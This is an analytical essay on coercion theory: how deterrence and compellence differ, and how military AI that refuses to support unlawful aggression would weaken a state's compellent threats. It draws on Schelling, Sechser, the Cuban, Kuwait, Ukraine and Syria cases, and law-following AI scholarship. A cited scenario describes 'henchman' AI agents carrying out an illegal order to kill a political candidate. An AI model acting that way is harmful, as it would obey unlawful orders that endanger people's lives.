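# Coercive threats and military AI that refuses aggression

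## Deterrence, compellence and the objection to AI that refuses aggression

In international relations, coercion means influencing a state's choices by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. It has two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another state from starting something. Compellence is a threat, sometimes backed by limited force, meant to make another state do something, stop something or give something up. The distinction dates from the 1960s, when it was used in debates about nuclear strategy and the war in Vietnam. It is also relevant to a newer proposal that governments should build military AI so that it declines to help start unlawful wars. A critic can grant that a country with such AI would still defend itself and deter attack, but still object that it would have given up compellence while its rivals kept it.

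### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling started from the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Taking is brute force, which needs no cooperation from the other side and succeeds or fails depending on which side is stronger. Making someone give is coercion, which works on the other side's wants and fears. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, Biddle stresses that this leaves the decision to the coerced state, so even a weak state has some influence over the outcome. Officers do not always use the terms this way. Biddle found an unpublished draft of the main American doctrine manual that used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force.

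Brute force can occupy a mine or expel a garrison, but it cannot by itself make a government sign a treaty or call off a militia, because someone on the other side has to do those things. Schelling compares coercion to a hold that hurts a prisoner until he walks to jail on his own legs. Coercion can in principle obtain anything the target is able to do, and the challenger (the state making the threat) never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. This matters for the debate about AI because a machine that would refuse to attack can weaken a threat without ever receiving the order, if the target expects it to refuse.

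Whether an act of violence is brute force or coercion depends on its purpose. Soldiers who burn a village to clear the land are using brute force, but if they burn it to make the next village obey, they are using coercion. This works only if the people in the next village know what the soldiers want and believe that obeying will spare them, because they have no reason to obey if they expect their village to be burned anyway.

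### One army, two threats

In a simple case of deterrence, two invented states, Varda and Ostrel, face each other across a river. Varda keeps an armoured division on its own bank, announces that the division will fight if Ostrel's troops cross, and then waits. Ten years pass without a crossing, and nobody in Ostrel ever has to explain why.

Now a new government in Varda wants Kesh, a copper-mining district on Ostrel's side. The division has not moved, but the government threatens to cross the river unless Ostrel leaves Kesh by the first of the month. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this second kind of threat in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, after finding "coercion" too broad and "intimidation" too vague.

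The main change is who must move first. While Varda was deterring Ostrel, war required Ostrel to act. Now Ostrel can defy Varda by doing nothing, and Varda must either attack or show that it was bluffing. Schelling compared deterrence to parking a car across the road, which leaves the other driver to choose whether to collide. He compared compellence to threatening to ram a parked car, which is harder to arrange because the driver must be going too fast to stop. Often the only way to make a compellent threat believable is to begin carrying it out and continue until the target gives way, so the challenger must be able to withstand the strain of its own pressure for that long.

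Varda also had to set a deadline. A deterrent threat such as "if you cross" doesn't need one, but a demand without a time limit lets the target put off its answer indefinitely. The date is hard to choose, because the target needs enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Schelling thought a deadline essential. But Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open, and he treats the value of a deadline as something to test.

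A compellent demand is also harder to interpret than a deterrent one. "Stay on your side" is clear, but "Leave Kesh" leaves Ostrel unsure whether Kesh includes the railway, whether its police may remain and, above all, what Varda will want next. Every threat carries a promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies; in a compellent threat, this promise is called the challenger's coercive assurance. Varda showed that it was keeping its old promise, not to shoot if Ostrel stayed back, every day that nobody fired. It cannot prove in advance that it will not demand the next valley after Kesh, except perhaps by a long record of keeping such promises.

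Compliance is also more visible under compellence than under deterrence. A state that refrains from crossing a river can say that it never meant to cross, but if Ostrel's troops marched out of Kesh before the first of the month, they would be obeying an order in public. Schelling's example was the Soviet Union in 1962, which could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. This kind of pressure can be self-defeating because it makes giving way worse for the target, as well as holding out. For that reason, Schelling saw some use in vague or private demands.

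In practice, deterrence and compellence are harder to tell apart. A threat to make a state stop something it is already doing is much like compellence, since the state has to change course. An American warning against installing missiles in Cuba failed as deterrence, and President Kennedy had to turn to compellence. His naval quarantine put warships in the path of Soviet freighters and left the next move to Moscow, which gave the demand some of the passive quality of a deterrent. States may also disagree about which kind of threat they are facing. Sechser recounts an academic dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw them as protecting Taiwan, but the political scientists Lebow and Stein argued that, from Beijing's point of view, they forced China to accept the division of its own country. To classify such cases for his count, Sechser asks whether the demand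 would change who physically holds what. A machine meant to refuse aggression would need a legal test instead, and a state does not always have legal title to what it physically holds.

### Why scholars think compellence harder

Most writers believe that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser collects four explanations, which he offers as reasons for research rather than as findings. Schelling pointed to the burden of the first move, which makes a compellent threat less believable. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, unlike giving in to a deterrent one. If Ostrel surrenders Kesh, it shows that it yields to threats. Robert Art held that compellence stirs up the target's passions because it brings pain and humiliation. The fourth explanation comes from behavioural psychology: people resist losing what they have, so a government may fight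 harder to keep a district than it would have fought to acquire it.

All four explanations are plausible, but none should count as established. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent", so there was little research to check them against. Schelling's explanation concerns the challenger's credibility, which an AI that refuses aggression would damage further. The other three concern the target's reluctance to yield, which would exist whatever machines the challenger owned. If those three account for most of the difficulty of compellence, it was a poor tool to begin with, and the challenger loses less when its AI refuses.

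### Where an AI could refuse

An anti-aggression constraint is a disposition built into a military AI to refuse to plan, support or carry out force that has no basis in self-defence or Security Council authorisation, the two grounds on which international law ordinarily lets states fight. It applies to the use of force, so Varda's foreign minister could still make any threat he liked. The constraint would affect the threat indirectly, by making the threatened attack harder to mount.

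How much harder refusal makes aggression depends on where the army uses AI. AI is a general technology rather than a single weapon. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares it to electricity and lists its uses as intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. An AI could refuse at three points on the way from a decision to an attack.

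- **Planning.** Varda's staff asks an AI to work out the crossing: bridging equipment, fuel, the order in which units move. The system declines. It probably knows more about the purpose of the operation than any system further down the line, but armies also draw up plans for wars they never intend to start, and a plan to cross the river could equally serve a counter-attack.
- **Targeting support.** The staff asks for a ranked list of Ostrel's air-defence sites. Here the system sees radars and coordinates, and the same list would be perfectly proper if Ostrel had attacked first. To refuse, it would need reliable information about how the conflict began.
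- **Weapons control.** The drones receive the order to launch and stay on the ground. A refusal here is the hardest for a commander to work around at short notice. It also asks the most of the machine that knows the least.

Human officers could write the plan themselves, as they always have, so a refusal at the planning stage alone might delay Varda by some weeks. A refusal by drones that make up half of its striking power would be much more serious.

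*Computer Says, "War"*, Erskine and Miller's preface to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, describes two ways existing technology could enter that decision: decision-support systems and automated self-defence. The constraint against aggression would mainly affect decision support. It permits automated self-defence, so it would not stop a system that misread an exercise as an attack from fighting.

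There is no public evidence that any fielded military system refuses aggression as such. Commercial chatbots turn down some requests, and suppliers set restrictions on military customers. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* discusses the 2026 quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which arose against the background of such restrictions. In both cases, the machine does not judge whether a war is lawful.

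### Law-following AI

The closest detailed model comes from legal scholarship. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider AI agents that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can do. They propose that such an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but only within the law. It should refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to reach a legal end. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its principal, much as a careful drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

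O'Keefe and colleagues' case is strongest for government. Officials often enjoy immunity from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to restrain them, and a state staffed by AI henchmen, which obey even illegal orders, would lack human employees who might have refused. In one military scenario, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to pass a secret order to a team of cyber agents to kill the opposing candidate. Henchmen would start carrying out the order, but law-following agents would refuse because it is murder and violates the laws of war. For such high-stakes uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would require the deployer to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

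Requiring an AI to refuse aggression goes further than requiring it to refuse murder. O'Keefe and colleagues treat parts of constitutional, criminal and basic tort law as central, and leave open which other laws should bind an agent. They are also open to agents sometimes taking actions that may turn out to be illegal. This allowance is sensible for most crimes, but in war it could defeat the rule against aggression, because governments that attack nearly always offer a legal argument, often based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. An agent that refused every action that might be illegal, however, would refuse to take part in some lawful wars. The field is still young, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise the themes of a meeting of more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus.

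### Machines that refuse and humans who command

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard argue that a machine should be able to disobey a soldier. Human soldiers already have such a right, though its breadth varies by country. An American may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires that an order respect human dignity and serve the needs of the service. Grimal and Pollard would have a future military AI run every order through a chain of separate checks. It would reject orders that break the law of armed conflict, and also lawful ones that arise from human failings such as revenge. They liken this to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake, and concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019. They address conduct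 within a war, not whether the war itself is lawful, which is a different and more political judgement.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel accepts that refusal may prevent violations, but objects that a commander whose machine blocks an unlawful strike has tried and failed to break the law rather than obeyed it, and that his own capacity to comply has shrunk. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, note that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them, and they want to protect the human freedom to hold back even where a strike would be legal. Their argument counts against machines that always use force up to the legal limit. It is compatible with an anti-aggression constraint, provided that a human can still call off an attack the constraint allows.

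There is a further danger when a military AI agrees to an operation. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may treat machine outputs as ["moral insulation"] between themselves and the killing.

The temptation that *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes could grow with a machine known for refusing unlawful wars, because a government could then present the lack of a refusal as proof that its war is legal.

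In practice, the constraint's effect on compellence depends on who can override the machine. If Varda's president can switch the constraint off in an afternoon, it gives Ostrel little reassurance and Varda keeps almost all its leverage. A constraint that binds the government more firmly restrains aggression more, but it also weakens the government's threats more.

### The objection and three answers

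O'Keefe and colleagues themselves observe that, from the principal's side, "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". The objection from compellence is that a constraint against aggression limits a state's ability to coerce others. A state that relies on constrained AI can repel an invasion and can credibly promise to do so. But it cannot credibly threaten to attack another state for refusing a demand, because its own machines would decline to support the attack. Its rivals, with unconstrained machines, can still make such threats, including against it. Openness makes the problem worse, since a government that advertises the constraint to reassure its neighbours also tells the targets of its demands that they can safely refuse.

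One answer accepts all of this and concludes that the handicap is serious, because compellence is an ordinary tool of powerful states and one side should not give it up alone. Another is that the loss is small, because compellent threats often fail, or because a constrained state would keep its lawful threats, its sanctions and whatever forces it can run without AI. A third is that the loss is a benefit, because most of the threats a state would lose are ones it is better off not making.

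## Which threats the constraint would remove and which it would leave

All three answers are only roughly right to assume that the constraint would remove compellent threats and leave deterrent ones. Whether a threat is deterrent or compellent depends on what the challenger wants the target to do, but whether a constrained AI would help carry it out depends on whether the attack would be lawful. The AI would therefore help carry out some compellent threats and refuse to help with some deterrent ones.

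### How a later refusal weakens an earlier threat

Ostrel's cabinet has until the first of the month to decide whether to give up Kesh. It can sensibly decide by working backwards from what happens if it refuses. Once the deadline passes, Varda's president must order the attack or drop the demand. If he orders it, the AI declines, because Ostrel has attacked nobody and the Security Council has not authorised force. Varda must then rely on its human crews alone. If they cannot take Kesh without unacceptable losses, the president will not order the attack, and if Ostrel's cabinet can work this out, it has no reason to leave.

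Suppose, for illustration, that losing Kesh would do Ostrel 10 units of harm and an attack would do it 40 in total. Ostrel does better to give way if the chance of an attack is above one in four, because the expected harm from defiance is then more than 10. Without the constraint, the cabinet puts the chance at 60 per cent, so the expected harm is 24 and Ostrel leaves Kesh. With the constraint, the cabinet puts the chance at 10 per cent, the expected harm falls to 4, and Ostrel stays. The constraint may also reduce the damage an attack could do. If Varda's human crews could inflict only 20 units of harm, Ostrel would stay as long as the chance of an attack was below one half.

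By contrast, Varda's deterrent threat would remain credible in the same example. If Ostrel considers crossing the river, it has to expect Varda's whole force to fight, including its machines, because repelling an invasion is lawful.

Ostrel's estimate falls further the more Varda's army relies on the AI, but not in proportion. If machines provide a tenth of the striking power, the other nine-tenths may still be enough to take a mining district, but if they provide half, Varda's generals may advise against trying. The effect also depends on what the machines do. If piloted aircraft cannot operate until drones have destroyed Ostrel's air defences, the drones' refusal keeps the piloted aircraft grounded too, even if the drones are only a small part of the force.

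Outsiders don't have good figures for how much real armies depend on AI. Erskine and Miller list arrangements American companies made in late 2024. Anthropic provided its models to defence and intelligence agencies through the data firm Palantir, Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model for uses such as planning military operations, and OpenAI joined the defence company Anduril to work on air defence. A constraint on systems like these would do little to weaken a government's compellent threats, because officers could take back the planning and the constraint permits most of the force used in air defence. It would weaken those threats seriously once attacking forces could no longer manage without AI.

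Ostrel also has to know what rule the AI follows, which may differ from the published one. Erskine and Miller point out that Meta's public terms for Llama continued to prohibit military uses while its partners offered versions under looser terms. A foreign government that had read only the public terms would have wrongly concluded that no military could use Llama. Varda could exploit such doubt by hinting that it has an override. But bluffing is risky. Lavikainen, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs about Russia's nuclear threats, observes that leaders have usually kept such threats implicit, because a state whose bluff is called must either act or lose credibility for its future threats. A well-known constraint makes a bluff easier to call, giving Varda a reason to threaten less often or more vaguely.

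### The law on threats of force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help defend another state, if an armed attack occurs, and Article 42 allows the Security Council to take military action to maintain or restore peace.

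The International Court of Justice (1996) said in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that if using force in a given case would be illegal, for whatever reason, then threatening to use it is illegal too. A state may not, for example, threaten force to obtain territory from another state, or to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Varda's demand for Kesh fits the territory example exactly.

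The words "or not follow" mean that the rule also covers deterrence. Varda might threaten to bomb Ostrel if it signs a trade treaty with a third country. That threat would be deterrent, since Ostrel would only have to refrain from signing, and it would be just as illegal as the demand for Kesh.

An advisory opinion is legal advice to a UN body rather than a judgment between two states. Still, the Court noted that no government, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had claimed a right to threaten force it could not lawfully use.

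Even a state acting in self-defence must keep its response necessary and proportionate, and must report it to the Security Council at once. Suppose Varda threatens to destroy Ostrel's capital if a single patrol crosses the river. The threat is meant to deter a real incursion, but the response would be far out of proportion. The judges took the same approach to nuclear deterrence. They reasoned that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, and that it becomes an unlawful threat if the defensive use envisaged would necessarily be disproportionate or unnecessary. An AI that applied these limits strictly would weaken threats of massive retaliation for small offences, although it would still help to repel the patrol.

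The Court holds that a threat is illegal if the attack it threatens would be illegal. Ostrel's cabinet reasons in a similar way when it concludes that it can ignore a threat because the AI will refuse to carry out the attack. If Varda could not fight without the AI, and the AI applied the law as the Court does, the threats that lost their credibility would be the ones that were already illegal.

### Lawful and unlawful threats

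The table below combines the two distinctions and gives a case for each combination.

| | The threatened force would be lawful | The threatened force would be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrent threat** | NATO to Russia, February 2025: an attack on the alliance will meet a "devastating" response. A constrained AI would support it. | Russia to states that might help Ukraine, February 2022: stay out, or face consequences without precedent. A constrained AI would refuse. |
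| **Compellent threat** | The Security Council to Iraq, November 1990: leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991 or face war. A constrained AI would support it. | Russia to the United States and NATO, winter of 2021–22: pull allied forces back from eastern Europe, with an army massed on Ukraine's border. A constrained AI would refuse. |

*Rutte warns Russia that any attack on NATO would have 'devastating' consequences* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, gave this warning at a press conference in Brussels. Article 51 of the UN Charter covers the response he described, provided that it stays proportionate, because it would be a response to an armed attack on a member state.

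The ultimatum over Kuwait shows that compellence can be lawful. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and the UN Security Council demanded that it withdraw. On 29 November the Council passed *Resolution 678* (1990) by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. The resolution gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply by 15 January 1991. After that, states co-operating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means", which diplomats understood to include war. The demand was compellent because it required an occupying army to leave by a deadline. Iraq stayed, and the coalition attacked two days after the deadline. The threat failed even though it was backed by lawful force, and a constrained AI would have had no ground for refusing to take part.

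Few authorisations will be as easy for a machine to check as UN Security Council Resolution 678, which identifies the states that may use force and the date from which they may do so. Its purpose is vaguer, because it allowed those states not only to free Kuwait but also to "restore international peace and security in the area". The Council also set no end date. In 2003, the American and British governments cited the resolution, together with later ones, as authority for invading Iraq. A constrained AI would have had to decide whether permission to expel an army in 1991 still covered removing a government twelve years later.

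The Security Council is also an unreliable source of permission. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In 1990, no permanent member was willing to use its veto to protect Iraq. However good its case, a challenger cannot get authorisation against a permanent member or a state that one is willing to protect with its veto. So the constraint would leave governments with some lawful compellence, but mostly against isolated states.

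Russia's demands before it invaded Ukraine are an example of compellence without legal justification. According to *Deter and Divide*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), Russia demanded that the United States and NATO stop enlarging the alliance, seek Russia's permission for exercises in eastern Europe, withdraw NATO forces from the former Warsaw Pact states and remove American nuclear weapons from Europe. On 31 December 2021, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, warned that without a constructive answer within a reasonable time Russia would take "every necessary action". The case is less clear-cut than Varda's demand for Kesh, because Lavrov named no military step and the demand to admit no new members would have required NATO only to refrain from acting. But withdrawing troops and weapons would have been a physical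 change, and Russia had been assembling an invasion force for months. Using force to obtain those concessions would have fallen under the Court's example about political paths. The allies offered to talk but would not discuss barring new members.

### Russia's warnings of February 2022

Russia's warnings to outsiders matter most for the claim that the constraint does not affect deterrence, because they were deterrent threats made to protect an attack. CNN (2022) reported that Vladimir Putin spoke minutes before his forces opened fire on Ukraine on 24 February. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* quotes him, in translation, as saying that anyone who tried to stand in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later, he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, blaming Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. On 5 March,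 he warned that a no-fly zone over Ukraine would be catastrophic for the whole world and that any country enforcing one would become a party to the conflict.

*Russia's Nuclear Threats During the Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), which the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) published two weeks into the war, judged that the threats were meant chiefly to keep NATO from joining the fighting. It also called their purpose aggressive, since they supported an attack on another country. The law supports that description. Ukraine was the victim of an armed attack, so other states had a right under Article 51 to help defend it. Russia had no right to attack them for doing so, and therefore, on the Court's reasoning, no right to threaten such an attack.

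The warnings seem to have had some effect. PISM's analysis found that fear of nuclear war influenced NATO's decision to stay out, while arms deliveries and sanctions went ahead. Williams and colleagues reviewed eighteen months of the war and thought Russian threats might have deterred intervention and slowed military aid, though the aid still grew in steps. Neither study can settle whether the threats worked, because NATO had other reasons to avoid war and had also ruled out armed intervention before the invasion. Russia was still making such threats in October 2025, when a deputy foreign minister told Washington to consider the severity of the consequences before giving Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles (Protz and Kutielieva, 2025, *Russian Foreign Ministry threatens US with "severe consequences"*).

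An anti-aggression constraint would in principle remove deterrence of this kind, but in practice it might not affect the nuclear threat. According to PISM, the alert of 27 February mainly added staff at command centres, and some Russian missiles in silos and on submarines are always ready for quick use. Officers can fire these without needing an AI that might refuse. The constraint would matter earlier, if an invading army depended on AI to advance, because without an invasion the nuclear warnings would have nothing to protect.

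Russia also offered a legal argument, as attacking governments nearly always do. In the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 24 February 2022* (2022), its ambassador told the UN Secretary-General that Russia was acting in self-defence under Article 51. An AI that accepted its own government's legal claims would have helped with the invasion and treated the warnings to NATO as proper deterrence. The constraint works only if the AI can reject such claims, but the government making them will usually control much of the information the AI receives.

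### Broad and narrow constraints

The broad constraint discussed so far would make the AI refuse all unlawful force. Designers worried about disputed cases might prefer a narrow one covering only manifest aggression.

Two texts could supply the definition of aggression. In Resolution 3314 of 1974, the UN General Assembly defined it as one state's use of armed force against another in breach of the UN Charter, and listed examples that include invasion, annexation, bombardment and the blockade of ports. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, reuses that list in defining a crime for which leaders can stand trial, but requires the act to be a manifest violation of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale".

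Broad and narrow constraints differ mostly in that threshold. A constraint built on the 1974 list alone would probably stop a night of air strikes on Ostrel's radar stations, because bombardment is on the list, although the Assembly allowed the Council to disregard acts that were not grave enough. Under Article 8 bis, a lawyer could argue that one night of strikes with few casualties falls short in gravity and scale. A broad constraint would block an operation like the strikes the United States threatened against Syria in 2013 over chemical weapons, while a narrow one might allow it. An armed reprisal is force used to punish an earlier wrong after the danger from it has passed. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, so a broad constraint would rule them out, but a narrow one could allow a small reprisal.

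The choice between a broad and a narrow constraint matters a great deal for compellence, because limited strikes are one of its main tools. A broad constraint would rule out the opening strikes that Schelling thought a challenger often needs to be believed, while a narrow one would still let Varda bomb a depot and threaten further strikes.

But even a narrow constraint makes the strikes it permits less coercive. A limited strike changes a target's behaviour mainly by showing that worse may follow. If Ostrel knows that Varda's machines will bomb depots but will not support an invasion, it knows roughly where the escalation ends and may decide to accept the loss of some depots. Varda would keep enough leverage for small demands but lose much of the leverage it needs for large ones such as Kesh.

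A state could also evade a narrow constraint by dividing its aggression into small strikes. Thirty strikes over two months may amount to a manifest violation even if no single strike does. An AI that helps plan the whole campaign could recognise this, but one that controls a single drone would have only one target to judge. Designers who chose the narrow constraint would have to make the system assess each proposed strike together with earlier ones.

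In exchange, the narrow rule is harder to evade with legal arguments in the largest cases. Honest lawyers can disagree about whether an old Security Council resolution authorises a new strike, or whether a state may strike another that is about to attack. There is less room for doubt about an invasion meant to overthrow a neighbour's government, whatever justification the invader gives the United Nations. An AI that refused only in such cases would wrongly refuse its own government less often, and governments would be more likely to accept it. Some designers would want the narrower rule for cases like NATO's threats against Serbia over Kosovo in 1998 and 1999, which the Council had not authorised.

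### Disputes over the status quo

The table also depends on agreement about what the status quo is. Lebow and Stein's argument about Taiwan was part of a wider dispute in the 1980s over extended deterrence, in which one state threatens a second to protect a third. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected cases of it, and Lebow and Stein replied that many of them were just as plausibly compellence. Another of their examples, which Sechser recounts, dates from 1903, when Panama broke away from Colombia and the United States threatened to defend it against a Colombian invasion. Washington was deterring an attack if the status quo was an independent Panama, but if Panama was still part of Colombia, Washington was forcing Colombia to give up a province by forbidding it to put down a revolt.

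The American threat to Colombia was deterrent by Sechser's test, which depends on who physically holds what. Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950 that American forces should not cross the 38th parallel into North Korea was also deterrent by this test, because no American forces had entered North Korea when he gave it. Some scholars call the warning compellent because Washington had already decided to cross.

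The test has an odd result when a state seizes what it wants before making threats. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an Aegean islet, called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish, and each warned the other to drop its claim. Sechser doesn't count these warnings as compellent threats because each followed a fait accompli, a quick seizure that the other side had to either accept or fight, so the other side could comply by doing nothing.

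Sechser states that his rule implies no judgement about rightful ownership, but an AI that applies the law would have to make one. In autumn 2022, Russia announced that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, parts of which its troops did not hold, and Russian officials signalled that they might defend the annexed land with nuclear weapons. By Sechser's test, the warning was deterrent where Russian troops were in control. Ukrainians could fairly call it a demand to surrender their territory, and Williams and colleagues suggest that Russia may have been trying to compel Western governments to restrain Ukraine's counter-offensives. Under either label, Russia could not lawfully use force to keep the land, because it had seized it illegally.

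Kuwait is the reverse case. After Iraq seized it, Iraq needed only deterrence to keep it, while the coalition needed compellence to make Iraq leave. A constraint that followed the law would have hindered Iraq's deterrence and helped the coalition's compellence. If Ostrel had seized Kesh from Varda last month, the same ultimatum from Varda could be lawful, and the AI would have grounds to support it. A seizure forty years ago would be much harder to assess. If two states claimed an islet in good faith, each state's AI might conclude that its own side was the defender.

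### How far the constraint and compellence overlap

The constraint would remove much of compellence, because governments usually use it to seek land, a change of policy or a change of government, and the Court's opinion rules out threatening force for these. It would leave compellence that enforces a Council decision or reverses an armed attack, and demands backed by sanctions or other pressure short of force. A narrow constraint would leave more threats available, since it may also allow limited strikes and reprisals. The constraint would also weaken deterrent threats that protect an aggressor's gains or promise wildly excessive retaliation.

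No one has published a count of how many real compellent threats fall into each group. Sechser deliberately compiled his list without regard to legitimacy, and it begins in 1918, twenty-seven years before the Charter. The objection applies most strongly to a government that wants to use threats to change its neighbours' borders or policies, if its attacking forces cannot fight without AI and the constraint is broad. A government that mainly wants to keep what it lawfully holds would lose much less.

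## The case that lost compellence is a serious handicap

People who regard the loss as serious start from a case in which persuasion and sanctions have failed to stop another state from doing something a government finds intolerable. The government can then go to war, put up with the situation, or threaten war and hope not to fight. If it relies on a constrained AI and has no lawful ground for force, it will probably have to put up with the situation. On this view, the constraint removes a humane option along with a brutal one, because nobody dies when a threat works.

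### Threats as a substitute for war

The political scientist Alexander George gave this view its best-known form. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) examined three American attempts, in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, to change an opponent's behaviour by threats and limited force. According to Levy's *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy*, George thought leaders had used this strategy for centuries without anyone working out its rules. He wanted a theory that combined threats with persuasion, inducements and accommodation to give leaders an alternative to war.

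A government without credible threats could still offer inducements. George's followers would reply that it would have to rely on them for everything it wanted from rivals, and that it would have to offer larger ones, which rivals may still refuse.

George thought coercive diplomacy was difficult. In *Forceful Persuasion*, George (1992) examined seven American cases, from the pressure on Japan that ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor to the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and concluded that the strategy is more likely to work when the objective is clear and when motivation is both high and unequal between the two sides. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* uses Vietnam as its cautionary case. President Johnson began bombing the North in 1965 without the urgency, motivation and timing that had helped Kennedy over Cuba, and ended up in a ruinous war. The claim is therefore only that a threat can, in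 the right conditions, achieve what would otherwise take a war, and that a government unable to make threats will miss those opportunities.

Byman and Waxman (2002), in *The Dynamics of Coercion*, argue that regional opponents kept defying the United States after the Soviet collapse left it without a military equal, partly because the need to hold coalitions together and satisfy domestic opinion limited how Washington could coerce them. This is a reason to worry about adding another constraint, such as military AI that refuses aggression. That constraint would also be unusually rigid, because a president can persuade a reluctant ally during a crisis, but a properly built AI constraint should not yield to that kind of pressure.

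### Cuba in 1962

Defenders of coercive diplomacy cite the Cuban missile crisis more than any other case. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites that the Soviet Union was secretly preparing for medium-range missiles. Kennedy kept the discovery quiet for about a week while his advisers argued over how to respond, and several of them wanted an immediate air strike. George and colleagues quote him as saying afterwards that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first twenty-four hours.

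On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine, which could keep more missiles out of Cuba but did nothing about the ones already there. To remove those he needed the threat of an air strike or an invasion, and American forces were visibly assembling in Florida for both. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases. This was close to an ultimatum, although Robert Kennedy avoided the word. He also offered to take American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey within a few months, provided that Moscow never mentioned the bargain. The next morning Khrushchev announced that the missiles would leave Cuba. In public he had obtained only a conditional American promise not to invade the island, and the exchange over Turkey stayed secret for more than twenty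 years.

The legal basis for all this was weak. Cuba was a sovereign state that had agreed to host the missiles, and no rule of international law clearly forbade them. Nobody had attacked the United States, so Kennedy's lawyers avoided claiming self-defence. They relied instead on a vote by the Organization of American States, a regional body, recommending that its members act. But Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional bodies from enforcement action without authorisation from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lawyers answered that a recommendation was not enforcement, and that the Council had let the quarantine go ahead without condemning it. An invasion would have been much harder to justify legally.

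A military AI under a broad constraint would therefore probably have refused to support the quarantine, and almost certainly the invasion. Under a narrow constraint, limited to manifest aggression, it might have helped to stop ships, but Kennedy would still have lost the threat against the missiles already in Cuba. He would have kept his deterrent threats, including his public warning that he would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union.

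Khrushchev had reasons to settle besides the threat of invasion. He got an American pledge not to invade Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey, near his own border. He also had cause to fear losing control of events, because on 27 October a Soviet battery in Cuba had shot down a U-2 without orders from Moscow. That same day he had himself proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, which suggests that a bargain without threats might have been possible. But he proposed it when American forces were days from being ready to invade, and before the crisis he had shown no interest in trading away missiles he had gone to such trouble to hide. The case supports George's mixture of pressure and concession, but it cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

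### Syria in 2013

The second case is more relevant to AI because the threat was of limited strikes from a distance, the kind of force that machines make cheaper. In August 2013, a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, said he would punish the Syrian government with limited strikes but would first ask Congress to approve them. On 9 September, his secretary of state, John Kerry, told reporters that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week, but said Assad would not do it. Russia took up the suggestion within hours. Five days later, American and Russian negotiators had a plan, and Syria had agreed to join the treaty that bans chemical weapons. By June 2014, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

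Almost no one had expected negotiation to get Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and those who regard lost compellence as a handicap can fairly say that no lawful threat was available. Syria had not attacked the United States, and Russia would have vetoed any resolution authorising force. The British government argued that international law permits intervention to relieve extreme humanitarian distress, but few other governments accept that doctrine, and the House of Commons voted against joining the strikes in any case. Under the Court's reasoning about threats, Obama's threat was probably illegal. But its result was lawful, and the Security Council endorsed it unanimously in a resolution that required Syria to carry out the plan.

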